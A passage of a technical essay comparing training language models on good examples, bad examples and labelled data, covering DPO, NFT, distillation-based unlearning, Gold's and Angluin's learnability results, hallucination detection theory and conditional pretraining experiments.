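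The method can take a lot of computation. If the best responses have a reward 2 higher than typical ones and β is 0.1, it keeps about one typical response in 485 million, so where good responses are rare, most of the sampling is wasted. Rafailov and colleagues similarly say that estimating Z takes too much computation for the formula to be of much direct use.

The two kinds of training also agree only if the network can represent p*. Reinforcement learning minimises the KL divergence from the model to p*, and cross-entropy on samples minimises the divergence from p* to the model. Both divergences are zero when the model matches p*. When the network can't match it, reinforcement learning mostly penalises producing outputs that p* makes very unlikely, while cross-entropy mostly penalises failing to cover outputs that p* makes likely. The two can then settle on different compromises, which is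 again the problem of shared parameters.

### Preference pairs fix ratios and nothing else

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula above for the reward, which gives β log[p*(y)/p_ref(y)] + β log Z. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the Z terms, so DPO needs no estimate of Z, but its loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities in each pair.

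Suppose annotators compare the same two responses many times and choose the first in 80% of cases. Let β be 1, and suppose the reference model assigns both responses the same probability. The DPO loss is then lowest when the trained model makes the first response four times as probable as the second. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 satisfy this, as do 0.004 and 0.001, and the loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is distributed among other responses. Most preference datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so even the ratio has no best value, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows.

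If comparisons linked every possible response to every other, the ratios and the rule that probabilities sum to one would determine a single distribution. Rafailov and colleagues make the equivalent point about rewards, that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal model. But a real dataset links only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. If the possible responses are A, B, C and D, and the dataset compares only A with B and C with D, the ratios don't determine how probability is divided between the two pairs.

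The model that DPO training produces depends on the starting model, the optimiser, when training stops and how the network generalises. None of these is part of the loss, so there is no single end point for a dataset to reproduce. One could sample from a particular DPO-trained model and train another model to imitate it, but that again requires having the DPO-trained model first.

### Reaching the right answers through the wrong ones

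The method in *NFT*, negative-aware fine-tuning, has a target that is fully defined. For one question, let c be the share of the old model's answers that are right. The old model's mixture of right and wrong answers, introduced earlier, is then

p_old(y) = c · p⁺(y) + (1 - c) · p⁻(y)

where p⁺ is the distribution of the right answers and p⁻ that of the wrong ones. The aim is to turn the model into p⁺. Like rejection-sampling fine-tuning, NFT imitates the right answers, but it also rearranges the mixture into an "implicit negative policy", which depends on the model p in training:

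p⁻_implied(y) = [p_old(y) - c · p(y)] / (1 - c)

The central theorem is that, with unlimited data and model capacity, training this policy on the wrong answers alone has the same optimum, p = p⁺, as training on the right answers. This is because maximum likelihood on the wrong answers makes the implied policy equal to p⁻, and since p_old and c are fixed, that can happen only when p = p⁺.

In the earlier example, the model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with 398, 418, 428 and 408, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Only 408 is right, so c is 0.05. The wrong answers never include 408, so the implied policy must give it zero probability. This requires 0.05 - 0.05 · p(408) = 0, so p(408) = 1, and the model has found the right answer from wrong answers only.

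This is consistent with the earlier point that knowing 418 is wrong does not establish that 408 is right. That point concerned a single rejected answer, which reveals little about the others. An unlimited sample of the answers the checker rejected reveals much more, because the old model does produce 408, yet 408 never appears in the sample. NFT also uses c and p_old, neither of which is in the file of wrong answers.

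Maximum likelihood on bad examples turns out to be another way to derive a negative weight on them. At the first step, when p still equals p_old, a right answer has a weight of 1 in the gradient and a wrong answer has a weight of -c/(1 - c). If 4 of 16 answers are right, each of the 12 wrong ones has a weight of -1/3, and the weights sum to zero. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the standard deviation. In this example it gives weights of 1.73 and -0.58, which are in the same proportion. *NFT* proves that the two gradients are equal for on-policy data if NFT multiplies the loss on each question by √((1 - c)/c). With 1 - c as the multiplier, NFT matches Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division.

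GRPO and NFT stop matching once the model being trained has moved away from the model that generated the answers. GRPO drops an answer's gradient when the answer's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction, whereas NFT changes the answer's weight gradually.

The working algorithm also departs from the theorem. It applies the mixture formula to single tokens with c set to the success rate for the whole question, although the correct c after a given prefix would be the chance of success from that point on. The implied probability can become negative if the model makes a wrong answer much more likely than before, so the algorithm sets a floor under the ratio of the implied probability to the old one. A floor near zero is closest to the theory, but it lowered accuracy. The default floor of 1 stops the penalty from growing when a wrong answer becomes more likely.

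*NFT* compares the method with rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on two Qwen2.5 models. The scores are average percentage accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

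By the paper's estimate, positive data account for about 80% of the gain at 32B and negative data for the rest. Positive examples alone leave a gap of 3.4 points in the smaller model and 6.4 in the larger one.

Under the theorem's assumptions there would be no gap. One round of training would be enough for the training questions, because p⁺ contains no wrong answers. The experiments ran for 320 rounds, each with 16 sampled answers per question and 16 gradient steps, so the model presumably never came close to the optimum of any round. The comparison measures how quickly each method reaches useful performance, which the equality of end points does little to predict.

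The wrong answers account for only part of the gap. NFT gave more weight to questions the model usually failed, while the rejection-sampling runs weighted all questions equally, and a separate test found that favouring hard questions improves accuracy. Still, rejection sampling made the models' outputs less varied over time, while NFT made them more varied, which might explain part of the difference.

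Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to robot control in *π-StepNFT*. They trained the model to rank a positive and a negative version of itself instead of fitting the two parts separately.

### Choosing text that repeats less

The simplest way to put the argument into practice is to select the training data, and research on repetitive text offers a test. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, the study behind the Repetition Dropout method, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the training texts of five datasets by how often they repeat a two-word sequence. They divided each dataset into six parts of equal length, from least to most repetitive, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part with ordinary cross-entropy. On every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. The models also repeated themselves more than ten times as much as their training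 data did.

So selection helps, but the exaggeration is a problem for the claim about end points. A model that reached the minimum of cross-entropy would match the data's probabilities, and text sampled from it would repeat itself about as often as the data does. Li and colleagues did not sample but took the most probable token at each step, which can produce loops that appear nowhere in the training text.

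A similar pattern appeared in a larger model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in its continuations were repeats. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a repetition rate of 5.5%, reduced this to 15.1%. Fine-tuning instead on Wikipedia sentences recast as instructions, with a rate of 10.3%, raised it to 54.1%. Positive examples alone therefore had a large effect, but Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in much more than repetition, so the comparison can't show that repetition in the data was the cause.

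Repetition Dropout was the paper's attempt to isolate the cause by hiding repeated words from the model's attention. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. ScaleGrad, another changed training objective, rescales gradients to favour words that have not yet appeared.

| Training | Repeated two-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.1% | 21.98 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 36.8% | 21.93 |
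| Cross-entropy, random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.50 |
| ScaleGrad | 12.5% | 24.72 |
| Cross-entropy, repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective may not be the main cause of loops, since a model trained with it can avoid them if it does not learn from repetitions. Their result supports this conclusion but is weak evidence that data can replace the negative loss. Li and colleagues tested only the token-level version of unlikelihood, and in the experiments by Welleck and colleagues the sequence-level version reduced repetition much more than the token-level one. ScaleGrad also reduced repetition nearly as much as Repetition Dropout, while raising perplexity about half as much.

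Hiding or removing repetition raises perplexity because it takes away good examples along with the pattern that causes the loops. Li and colleagues examined 300 repetitions in human text and found that almost half served a grammatical purpose, while about a quarter concerned the subject of the text, as when an article on a species keeps naming it. An unlikelihood term applied to the model's own loops can be more selective.

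### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a use for something very similar to the fixed set of samples from the final model described above. They began with small models that had learned both a wanted and an unwanted skill. They wanted to remove Korean from a model that knew English and Korean, and multiplication and division from a model that could do all four arithmetic operations.

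They removed the unwanted skill in three ways. One, GradDiff, puts a negative weight on the unwanted text and a positive weight on the wanted text. In the language model, it raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to more than 30 at every learning rate tested, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.15. Then they trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. This stage, called distillation, uses no negative term. The student trains by cross-entropy, with the unlearned model's next-token probabilities as targets.

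Like their teachers, the students had the wanted skill and lacked the unwanted one. Lee and colleagues then tried to bring the unwanted skill back by training both for 500 steps on the unwanted text, using whichever of ten learning rates worked best. The unlearned teachers recovered it quickly. The students recovered it far more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on data without the unwanted skill. Training on positive targets had therefore removed the skill more thoroughly than the negative loss used to produce those targets.

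A companion experiment shows that the fresh start was essential. Lee and colleagues trained the original model, which had both skills, to match the outputs of a model that had never been trained on the unwanted data. The outputs matched almost perfectly on both wanted and unwanted text. Yet this model relearned the unwanted skill quickly, while a randomly initialised network trained on the same targets did not. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same outputs and still behave very differently after a little more training. If the goal is to remove a capability, reaching "the same end point" has to mean more than producing the same probabilities, and training an existing model on a dataset may not be enough even when those probabilities are exactly right.

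However, this differs somewhat from training on a file of good examples, because the students learned from full probability distributions rather than sampled text. They also took the original training text as input, including the Korean and multiplication, so the method does not keep unwanted text out of the training file.

Training a new network also takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues tried a version that needs less. It partly scrambles the unlearned model's weights with noise, then repairs the model by distillation. At its strongest setting on the small models, it matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. On Gemma-2-2B, a model they had not trained, it made dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge harder to recover, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 4.88% lower on average. They attribute the lower scores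 to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

The comparison model is the purest version of the positive-data approach. It was trained from scratch on data without the unwanted skill and without a negative term, and the other models' robustness was measured against it. But this approach requires sorting the entire training corpus, which is often infeasible at scale. The negative loss needed labels for less than 0.01% of that corpus, and the resulting model could then supply targets for the rest.

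## The argument that good examples alone cannot show what is forbidden

Filtering a corpus requires someone who can recognise the bad text in it. The opposing argument is about the learner, which is trained only on the remaining text and has no direct evidence of why an output is missing from it.

### Demonstrations and feedback

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score answers the model has written. Goldberg (2023) asks why this should work better than imitating good human answers. He does not find the common explanation very convincing, because imitation works well in practice. According to that explanation, most questions have many good answers, but imitation penalises every wording except the one in the training data.

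He gives more weight to an argument from learning theory. Whoever writes the demonstrations decides what the learner sees, so a hostile or careless demonstrator can leave out the examples that would correct a mistake. Suppose every subtraction in the file takes a smaller number from a larger one, and the model comes to answer zero whenever it subtracts a larger number from a smaller one. None of the demonstrations contradicts this. But if the model answers "3 - 5 = 0", a teacher only has to mark that answer truthfully to expose the mistake, whatever the demonstrations left out.

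Goldberg's main argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, concerns factual questions that the model cannot answer. Imitating a correct answer teaches the model to use what it knows, but only if it already knows the answer. Otherwise, imitation teaches it at best to memorise one fact, and at worst to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned, so the person writing the demonstrations cannot avoid including answers the model doesn't know. When a scorer judges the model's own answers instead, invented answers score badly because they are mostly wrong.

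The same difficulty affects demonstrations of "I don't know", because the person writing them cannot tell which questions should get that answer. Reinforcement learning cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some demonstrations. He also suggests a high reward for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for wrong answers. For example, if these rewards are 1, 0 and -3, an answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of 4p - 3, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.75. Goldberg warns that such a scheme is hard to get right, and that the model may learn to abstain too often.

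This is a good argument against demonstrations written without reference to the model, but it does not show that training needs a loss that lowers probability. A developer could ask the model each question 20 times, have a checker count the right answers, and write "I don't know" as the positive example wherever the count is below 15. The resulting file would contain only outputs to imitate, though it would go out of date as the model changed, and making it would require a checker that recognises wrong answers. Goldberg's definition allows for this, because he counts any method with an external scorer as reinforcement learning, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on positive examples.

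### Gold's theorem

The formal version of the argument about missing demonstrations goes back to a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes his model as a game between a learner and an adversary. A language is any set of strings, and there are no prompts. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. The adversary shows the target's strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every string. After each string, the learner names a candidate and is not told whether it is right. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if it always names the target from some point on.

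The learner can fail even with Gold's demonstrator, which is weaker than the one Goldberg imagines because it can delay an example but cannot withhold it forever.

In learning theory, a positive example is a string in the target language and a negative example is a string outside it, regardless of how training uses them. Calling these strings "valid" and "invalid" avoids confusion with examples whose probability is raised or lowered in training.

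Gold's standard case is the collection of all finite languages plus one infinite language. Suppose the strings are the numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., the infinite language is the set of all of them, and a learner can identify every finite set. An adversary shows the learner the number 1 over and over. The target might be {1}, so the learner must eventually name {1}. The adversary then shows 2 over and over until the learner names {1, 2}, moves on to 3, and continues forever. Every number appears, so this is a valid presentation of the infinite set, but the learner keeps changing its answer and never settles on that set. Any learner that succeeds on all the finite sets therefore fails on the infinite one.

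Guessing the infinite set early doesn't help. If the target is {1, 2}, every further valid example also belongs to the infinite set, so none of them can correct the mistake.

Labels solve the problem. Suppose the adversary now has to show every number, labelling it valid if it is in the target and invalid if it is not. The learner names the infinite set until the first invalid number appears. From then on, it names the set of all numbers labelled valid so far. If the target is finite, an invalid number must eventually appear, and all the valid numbers will have appeared after some finite time.

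Gold showed that labels are enough for learning any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner guesses the first language on its list that fits every label so far. Each wrong language listed before the target differs from the target on some string, and the learner rules it out once it sees that string's label. To do this, the learner must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. Countability is a mild condition, since computer programs can define only countably many languages.

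### When valid examples are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can identify every language in a countable collection from valid examples. Each language must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings. Any other language in the collection that is a subset of it must lack at least one of those strings. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can name that language without the risk that the target is one of these subsets. As Kalavasis and colleagues point out, the learner also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales.

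Some collections of infinite languages meet the condition. Let candidate i be the set of all multiples of i. The number i is a tell-tale on its own, because any candidate that contains i also contains every multiple of i. The learner can name the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen.

Other collections fail, including a simple one that bears on negative examples. Its first candidate allows every number, and each of the others forbids exactly one number. The first candidate has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits a candidate that forbids some number outside the set. Valid examples therefore cannot settle whether any number is forbidden, although a single example labelled invalid would.

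If the learner knows that exactly one number is forbidden, valid examples are enough to find it. The learner names the smallest number it has not yet seen, and eventually that is the forbidden number, s. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the task becomes impossible if even one example may be false, because s itself might then appear in the list. The paper also studies pairs in which exactly one item is valid and the learner isn't told which. Here every correct pair contains s, so the learner can find it even if a finite number of pairs are false.

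Pairs without a direction generally reveal less than clean valid examples, though. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that some collections can be identified from valid examples but not from such pairs, and that on clean data any collection identifiable from the pairs is also identifiable from valid examples. Preference datasets do give each comparison a direction, but the rejected response may be acceptable and merely worse than the other.

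### Producing valid strings without knowing the language

A model that writes text only has to produce strings that belong to the language it has learned, not identify that language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed Gold's task to reflect this. After each example, the algorithm outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it succeeds if all its outputs are valid from some point on. They proved that some algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of infinite languages, using only valid examples.

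The algorithm builds a chain of candidates that fit the examples so far, each one inside the candidate before it. After some finite time the target is part of this chain. The algorithm doesn't determine where in the chain the target is, but a string from a candidate far enough down the chain is also in the target.

For the collection with at most one forbidden number, an even simpler method is to always output the smallest number that has neither appeared as an example nor been output before. This produces s at most once, and every output after that is valid. The method works without determining what s is or whether there is a forbidden number at all.

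So by this theorem, good examples are enough to learn to produce good outputs. The guarantee is weak, because the algorithm may make any finite number of errors first. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to each target and each ordering of the examples separately, so the speed of convergence may depend on both.

### Producing every valid string

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm produces a wide range of strings early on, some of them invalid, and later gives up more and more of the target language to keep its output valid. They left open whether an algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

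Kalavasis and colleagues studied the question with random examples instead of examples chosen by an adversary. The learner receives independent samples from an unknown distribution that gives every valid string some probability and every invalid string none. After training, the generator should be able to produce every valid string not in its training data, which they call breadth, and no other string.

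Their main theorem is that no algorithm can do both if the collection isn't identifiable in the limit. The proof applies only to generators for which one can compute whether they can ever produce a given string, which includes any generator that writes one token at a time using a finite amount of computation for each. Later work removed this restriction. Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju constructed a collection on which every generator fails. They and, independently, Kalavasis and colleagues then extended the result to all collections that violate a variant of Angluin's condition.

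The collection with at most one forbidden number shows why, in the version with an adversary. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, but holds back 1. Since 1 might be forbidden, the generator must eventually become unable to produce it. The adversary then shows 1 and holds back another number that has not yet appeared, until the generator rules that one out too. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so nothing was forbidden, yet the generator has wrongly ruled out a valid number infinitely many times.

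A learner given labelled invalid strings as well as valid ones can achieve both goals for every countable collection. The probability of failure then falls exponentially with the number of examples, at a rate that depends on the distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that feedback after initial training can be crucial for reducing invented answers without narrowing what a model can say.

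The impossibility is less severe if a generator may miss a few valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues show that it still holds when the generator may miss any finite number, but they assume that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. Without that assumption, the generator can solve the example by ruling out only the smallest unseen number at each step. If s is forbidden, it eventually becomes the smallest unseen number and stays that way. If nothing is forbidden, the generator misses only one valid number at a time, though which one keeps changing.

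The theorem is also hard to apply directly to a neural language model. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its full distribution can produce any string. It therefore has complete breadth, but it can also produce invalid strings. Training on labelled invalid examples doesn't change this, since neither unlikelihood nor a negative weight can lower a softmax probability to zero. The theorem applies more naturally to systems that discard improbable tokens. For other systems, it is more useful to measure how often the model produces invalid text.

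### Allowing some errors

In 2026, researchers began to study generators that never completely stop making errors. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, rank all strings by plausibility and give each one a deadline. They measure the share of valid strings that the generator produces on time over longer and longer stretches of the ranking.

Without deadlines, an algorithm from earlier work eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the target language by this measure. Half is the best possible, because the adversary can show the other half first and the generator isn't allowed to repeat it. Ganju and colleagues prove that for some collections of languages, however generous the deadlines, any generator that eventually stops making errors produces a share on time that keeps dropping back toward zero.

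If the generator may keep making errors, as long as their share of its outputs shrinks toward zero, it can again produce half of the language on time for every countable collection. The deadlines have to grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. If the deadline for the string at rank i is i², for example, the number of errors in the first t outputs has to grow roughly as fast as the square root of t, or on the order of a thousand errors in the first million outputs. The generator has to sometimes output strings outside the smallest language that fits its examples, even though they may be errors, because otherwise it falls behind when the true language is larger.

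Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that tolerating a fixed share of errors makes more collections learnable. For every error rate, there are collections that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. For some collections, every algorithm has at least one target language from which it never produces a valid string. However, all of these collections are uncountable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that a finite number of errors is enough for countable collections, so this hierarchy of error rates probably matters little for languages that a computer program could define.

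These results weaken the case for labelled invalid examples when a developer can accept occasional errors and partial coverage, because valid examples alone are then enough, at least in the limit. However, the theorems do not bound the number of examples a real model would need, and an error rate that eventually vanishes may stay high for a long time.

### Detecting errors, and learning from incomplete labels

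Recognising invalid outputs is as hard as identifying the language. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees valid examples and can check whether a language model is able to produce a given string. The detector must eventually decide correctly whether everything the model can produce is valid. They prove that such a detector exists for a countable collection of languages exactly when the collection is identifiable in the limit.

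A detector that can identify the target language only has to compare the model's possible outputs with that language. Conversely, any working detector can be used to identify the target language by running it on each candidate language as if that candidate were the model's set of outputs. Valid examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks some valid string, and the detector eliminates every candidate that contains an invalid one, leaving only the target.

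If the examples include every string in the domain, each labelled valid or invalid, detection is possible for every countable collection. The detector reports no errors until it finds that the model can produce a string labelled invalid. It can therefore establish that a model makes errors, but it can never confirm that the model makes none.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the collection of multiples and write that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a mistake, because the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, as the greatest common divisor method shows. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

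They also present their results as theoretical support for human feedback. Their model assumes error-free data, unlimited computation and a sharp line between correct and incorrect statements. They explain that these idealisations strengthen an impossibility result, because the task would presumably be harder in practice. But the same idealisations weaken the positive result, which requires a list that eventually includes every incorrect statement. Human reviewers will only ever label a tiny fraction of them.

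Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, examine a more realistic kind of labelling, in which the learner receives examples from a target language and from a harmful language that may overlap with it. A string is safe if it belongs to the target language but not the harmful one. They prove that no algorithm can identify the safe language in every case, and that generating only safe strings is at least as hard as identification in Gold's model, which makes it impossible in general. Their standard is strict, because the algorithm must also detect when there are only finitely many safe strings, or none, and then stop generating strings.

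They explain the first result by saying that the harmful examples may not include every invalid string. In their proof, however, the target language is the set of all integers, so every unsafe integer eventually appears with a harmful label. The learner never gets confirmation that an integer is safe, because an integer shown as part of the target may later be labeled harmful. The learner has to identify the harmful language from that language's members alone, and the candidates form a growing chain much like Gold's. This is the original problem with good and bad exchanged, since a list of known bad outputs does not show that everything else is acceptable.

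### Absence as evidence

Children appear to be a counterexample to this argument. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes how people around a child constantly produce valid sentences and rarely give examples of invalid ones, yet the child is thought to work out the grammar. One explanation is that children, and perhaps language models, treat the absence of a phrase as evidence, which linguists call indirect negative evidence. If a phrase would be common were it acceptable, its absence from a large sample suggests that it isn't acceptable.

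The calculation is simple when the learner knows how often an output would appear if it were allowed. Suppose output s would make up a share q of all examples if allowed, and that forbidding it would divide its probability among the other outputs in proportion to their own probabilities. Suppose also that the learner initially considers the two cases equally likely. After m independent examples without s, the data are (1 - q)^m times as likely if s is allowed as if it is forbidden.

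| Share q if allowed | Examples without s | Probability that s is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 49.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.7% |

The same 5,000 examples are strong evidence about a common output but almost none about a rare one. Cross-entropy training uses such evidence automatically when a context occurs thousands of times. When a context occurs only once, the model has to generalise from other contexts, and whether it does so correctly depends on its architecture and training as well as the data.

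Random sampling alone does not let a learner infer that an output is forbidden because it hasn't appeared. Angluin showed in 1988 that if the learner knows nothing about the distribution except that it covers the target language, independent random examples don't make any collection of languages identifiable that wasn't already. An acceptable output may be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of examples without it is enough to rule it out. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, for any collection that isn't identifiable in the limit, every learner can face a target and a distribution for which, with probability at least one third, it names a wrong language infinitely often.

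Angluin also showed in the same 1988 report that a learner can identify the language with probability one if it knows a suitably computable list of distributions that could have produced the examples. This works because each distribution implies definite frequencies, so a long enough sample is enough to tell the distributions apart. Chater and Vitányi reached a related conclusion in 2007 about an idealised learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its data. If some computable process generates the text, this learner's predictions become accurate from valid examples alone.

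These positive results do not contradict Gold's theorem, because they make different assumptions. In Gold's setting, an adversary may present the examples in the most misleading order, and the learner must succeed on every order. Indirect negative evidence requires examples from a stable random process that the learner already knows a good deal about. The learner is also allowed to fail on sequences with probability zero, such as an endless run of the number 1 from a distribution that includes other numbers.

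Fine-tuning data often violate these assumptions. Suppose a file of customer-service replies contains no home addresses. The absence is strong evidence that employees are not allowed to give addresses out if thousands of customers asked for somebody's address, but no evidence if nobody asked. It is weak evidence if the developer removed every conversation that mentioned an address, including those in which giving one was appropriate. Someone who knows how the file was made can take this into account, but the examples do not contain this information.

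Unfiltered text can supply some of the missing information. Kalavasis and colleagues cite work from 1987 showing that even very simple categories, such as the points on one side of a line in the plane, cannot be learned from valid examples alone under a standard definition of learning from finite samples. A 1998 study gave the learner unlabelled examples as well. Comparing the two sets can show which outputs are common in general but missing from the good examples. Most later methods in this area use unlabelled examples to generate invalid ones.

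### What the data reveal and what the loss does

The learner in these theorems can be any rule that turns a list of strings into a guess or an output, so the impossibility results don't depend on a loss function. They show that some lists of valid strings fit several different languages, which no choice of gradient can change.

The argument from normalisation, that lowering one probability is the same update as raising others, assumes that somebody has already judged an output to be bad and addresses how to carry out the update. In the earlier example with four possible answers to 17 × 24, a person who rejects 418 can replace the negative loss with draws of 398, 428 and 408. The resulting file contains only positive examples in the sense that training raises their probability. But it is not a list of valid strings in Gold's sense, because two of the three answers are wrong. It also contains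 information that no ordinary collection of correct answers would include, since the person who made it left out 418 on purpose.

The two arguments are therefore compatible. Gold's theorem does not rule out replacing a negative loss with positive examples, as long as whoever chooses the examples knows which outputs are bad. Using a negative loss requires the same knowledge.

A negative loss doesn't always require new judgements about outputs. In token-level unlikelihood training, Welleck and colleagues took every negative token from an ordinary corpus and added only their own rule that repetition is bad.

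Experiments that compare training with and without negative examples do not directly test the theorems either. In the NFT comparison, for instance, rejection-sampling fine-tuning used the same checker as the methods that also trained on wrong answers, so its positive examples already reflected judgements about what was wrong. A closer test would compare these methods with imitation of correct answers collected without looking at the model's mistakes.

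## The argument that bad examples can be kept as data if they are labelled

Someone who deliberately leaves the wrong answer 418 out of a file of answers makes a judgement that the file doesn't record. They could instead keep the answer, label it as wrong, and train on the labelled text with ordinary cross-entropy. The file would then contain the labels that Gold's learner lacked, and the loss would still have no term for lowering the probability of any text. The model learns to write bad text after one marker and good text after another, and the user always supplies the marker for good text when generating.

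This method is called conditional training. A bad output with a bad label is a positive example in the sense used so far, because training raises its probability after that label. The method is meant to lower the output's probability after the good label, or at least not raise it.

### From scored text to a good label

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models from scratch in this way:

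1. Split each document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in computer code.
2. Score every segment with an automatic judge, such as a classifier for offensive language.
3. Put a special token in front of the segment, "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.
4. Train on all of the text, including the special tokens, by cross-entropy.
5. When generating, start the text with the good token.

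Bayes' rule gives the distribution that this produces. Let p(y) be the share of continuation y in the data after some context, and p(good | y) the probability that the judge marks y as good. After the good token, a model that fits the data perfectly assigns y the probability

p(y | good) = p(y) · p(good | y) / p(good)

where p(good) is the share of all continuations marked as good. If the judge is consistent, p(good | y) is either 1 or 0, so the bad continuations disappear and the good ones keep their proportions. Very strong unlikelihood training has the same end point, and so does simply deleting the bad examples.

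If a model could fit every context separately, the labelled bad examples would have no effect on what it writes after the token that marks good text. Any benefit comes from parameters shared across contexts. Most of an offensive document is ordinary grammar and fact, which the model can still learn from if the document is labelled but not if it is filtered out. Labelling each sentence also keeps bad sentences as context for good ones, so the model is trained on civil replies to insults.

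A judge's mistakes cause the same problem with labels as with a filter. If a fifth of the text is bad and the judge mislabels one in ten good segments and one in ten bad segments, 2.7% of the text marked as good is bad, and a perfectly fitted model reproduces that share.

### What a bad example does after the good label

Shared parameters can also do harm, as in the following very small model. Suppose the logit of an insult is u + s·v after the bad label, u - s·v after the good label, and u with no label. Both u and v are trainable, and s is a fixed number that measures how strongly the label affects the network. Let p be the probability of the insult after the bad label. A gradient descent step of size one on an insult with the bad label raises u by 1 - p and v by s(1 - p). The table shows how the insult's logit changes in each context when p is 0.5.

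| Strength of the label, s | After the bad label | No label | After the good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.625 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| 1 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +2.5 | +0.5 | -1.5 |

Cross-entropy on a bad text y labelled as bad works like a negative loss after the good label, making y less likely there, if the label is strong, but it makes y more likely there too if the label is weak. In a real network, a small step that raises log p(y | bad) changes log p(y | good) by the step size times the dot product of their gradients, and the method doesn't determine the sign of that product.

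In this example, the insult always becomes more likely when there is no label. Good examples lower u, so the net effect depends on the mix of good and bad examples. But the method gives no reason to expect better behaviour without a label than the corpus shows.

### Five methods on the same text

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering, unlikelihood and two methods that weight examples by their reward. Their models had 124 million parameters and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few experiments directly compare unlikelihood with labelled data.

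The three tasks were to avoid offensive language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker scored the text. Filtering removed documents with a low average score and repeated the rest to make up the lost volume. The unlikelihood term applied to every token of a segment that scored below the threshold. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each segment's cross-entropy by the exponential of its reward divided by a constant. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracted an estimate of the expected reward from the reward. The exponential keeps all these weights positive, so both methods still train the model to imitate bad segments, though less strongly.

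Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples to measure how much unwanted text a model wrote. On the first task, the average probability that a sample was toxic fell from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011 under conditional training. They used the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, as a rough measure of general ability.

| Method | Unwanted text | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Least on two tasks, second to filtering on code style | Best overall trade-off |
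| Filtering | Best or second-best on every task | Largest loss of any method on personal information and code style |
| Unlikelihood | Large reduction for toxicity, slight for the other two | Very poor on a reading test after toxicity training |
| Both reward-weighted methods | Slight reduction | Significant loss |

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering and both reward-weighted methods matched or beat conditional training, and unlikelihood came last. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search over ten rounds for prompts that would provoke bad output. The unlikelihood model was by far the most resistant to these prompts on toxicity but the least resistant on personal information. Every method left weaknesses that kept growing with further rounds.

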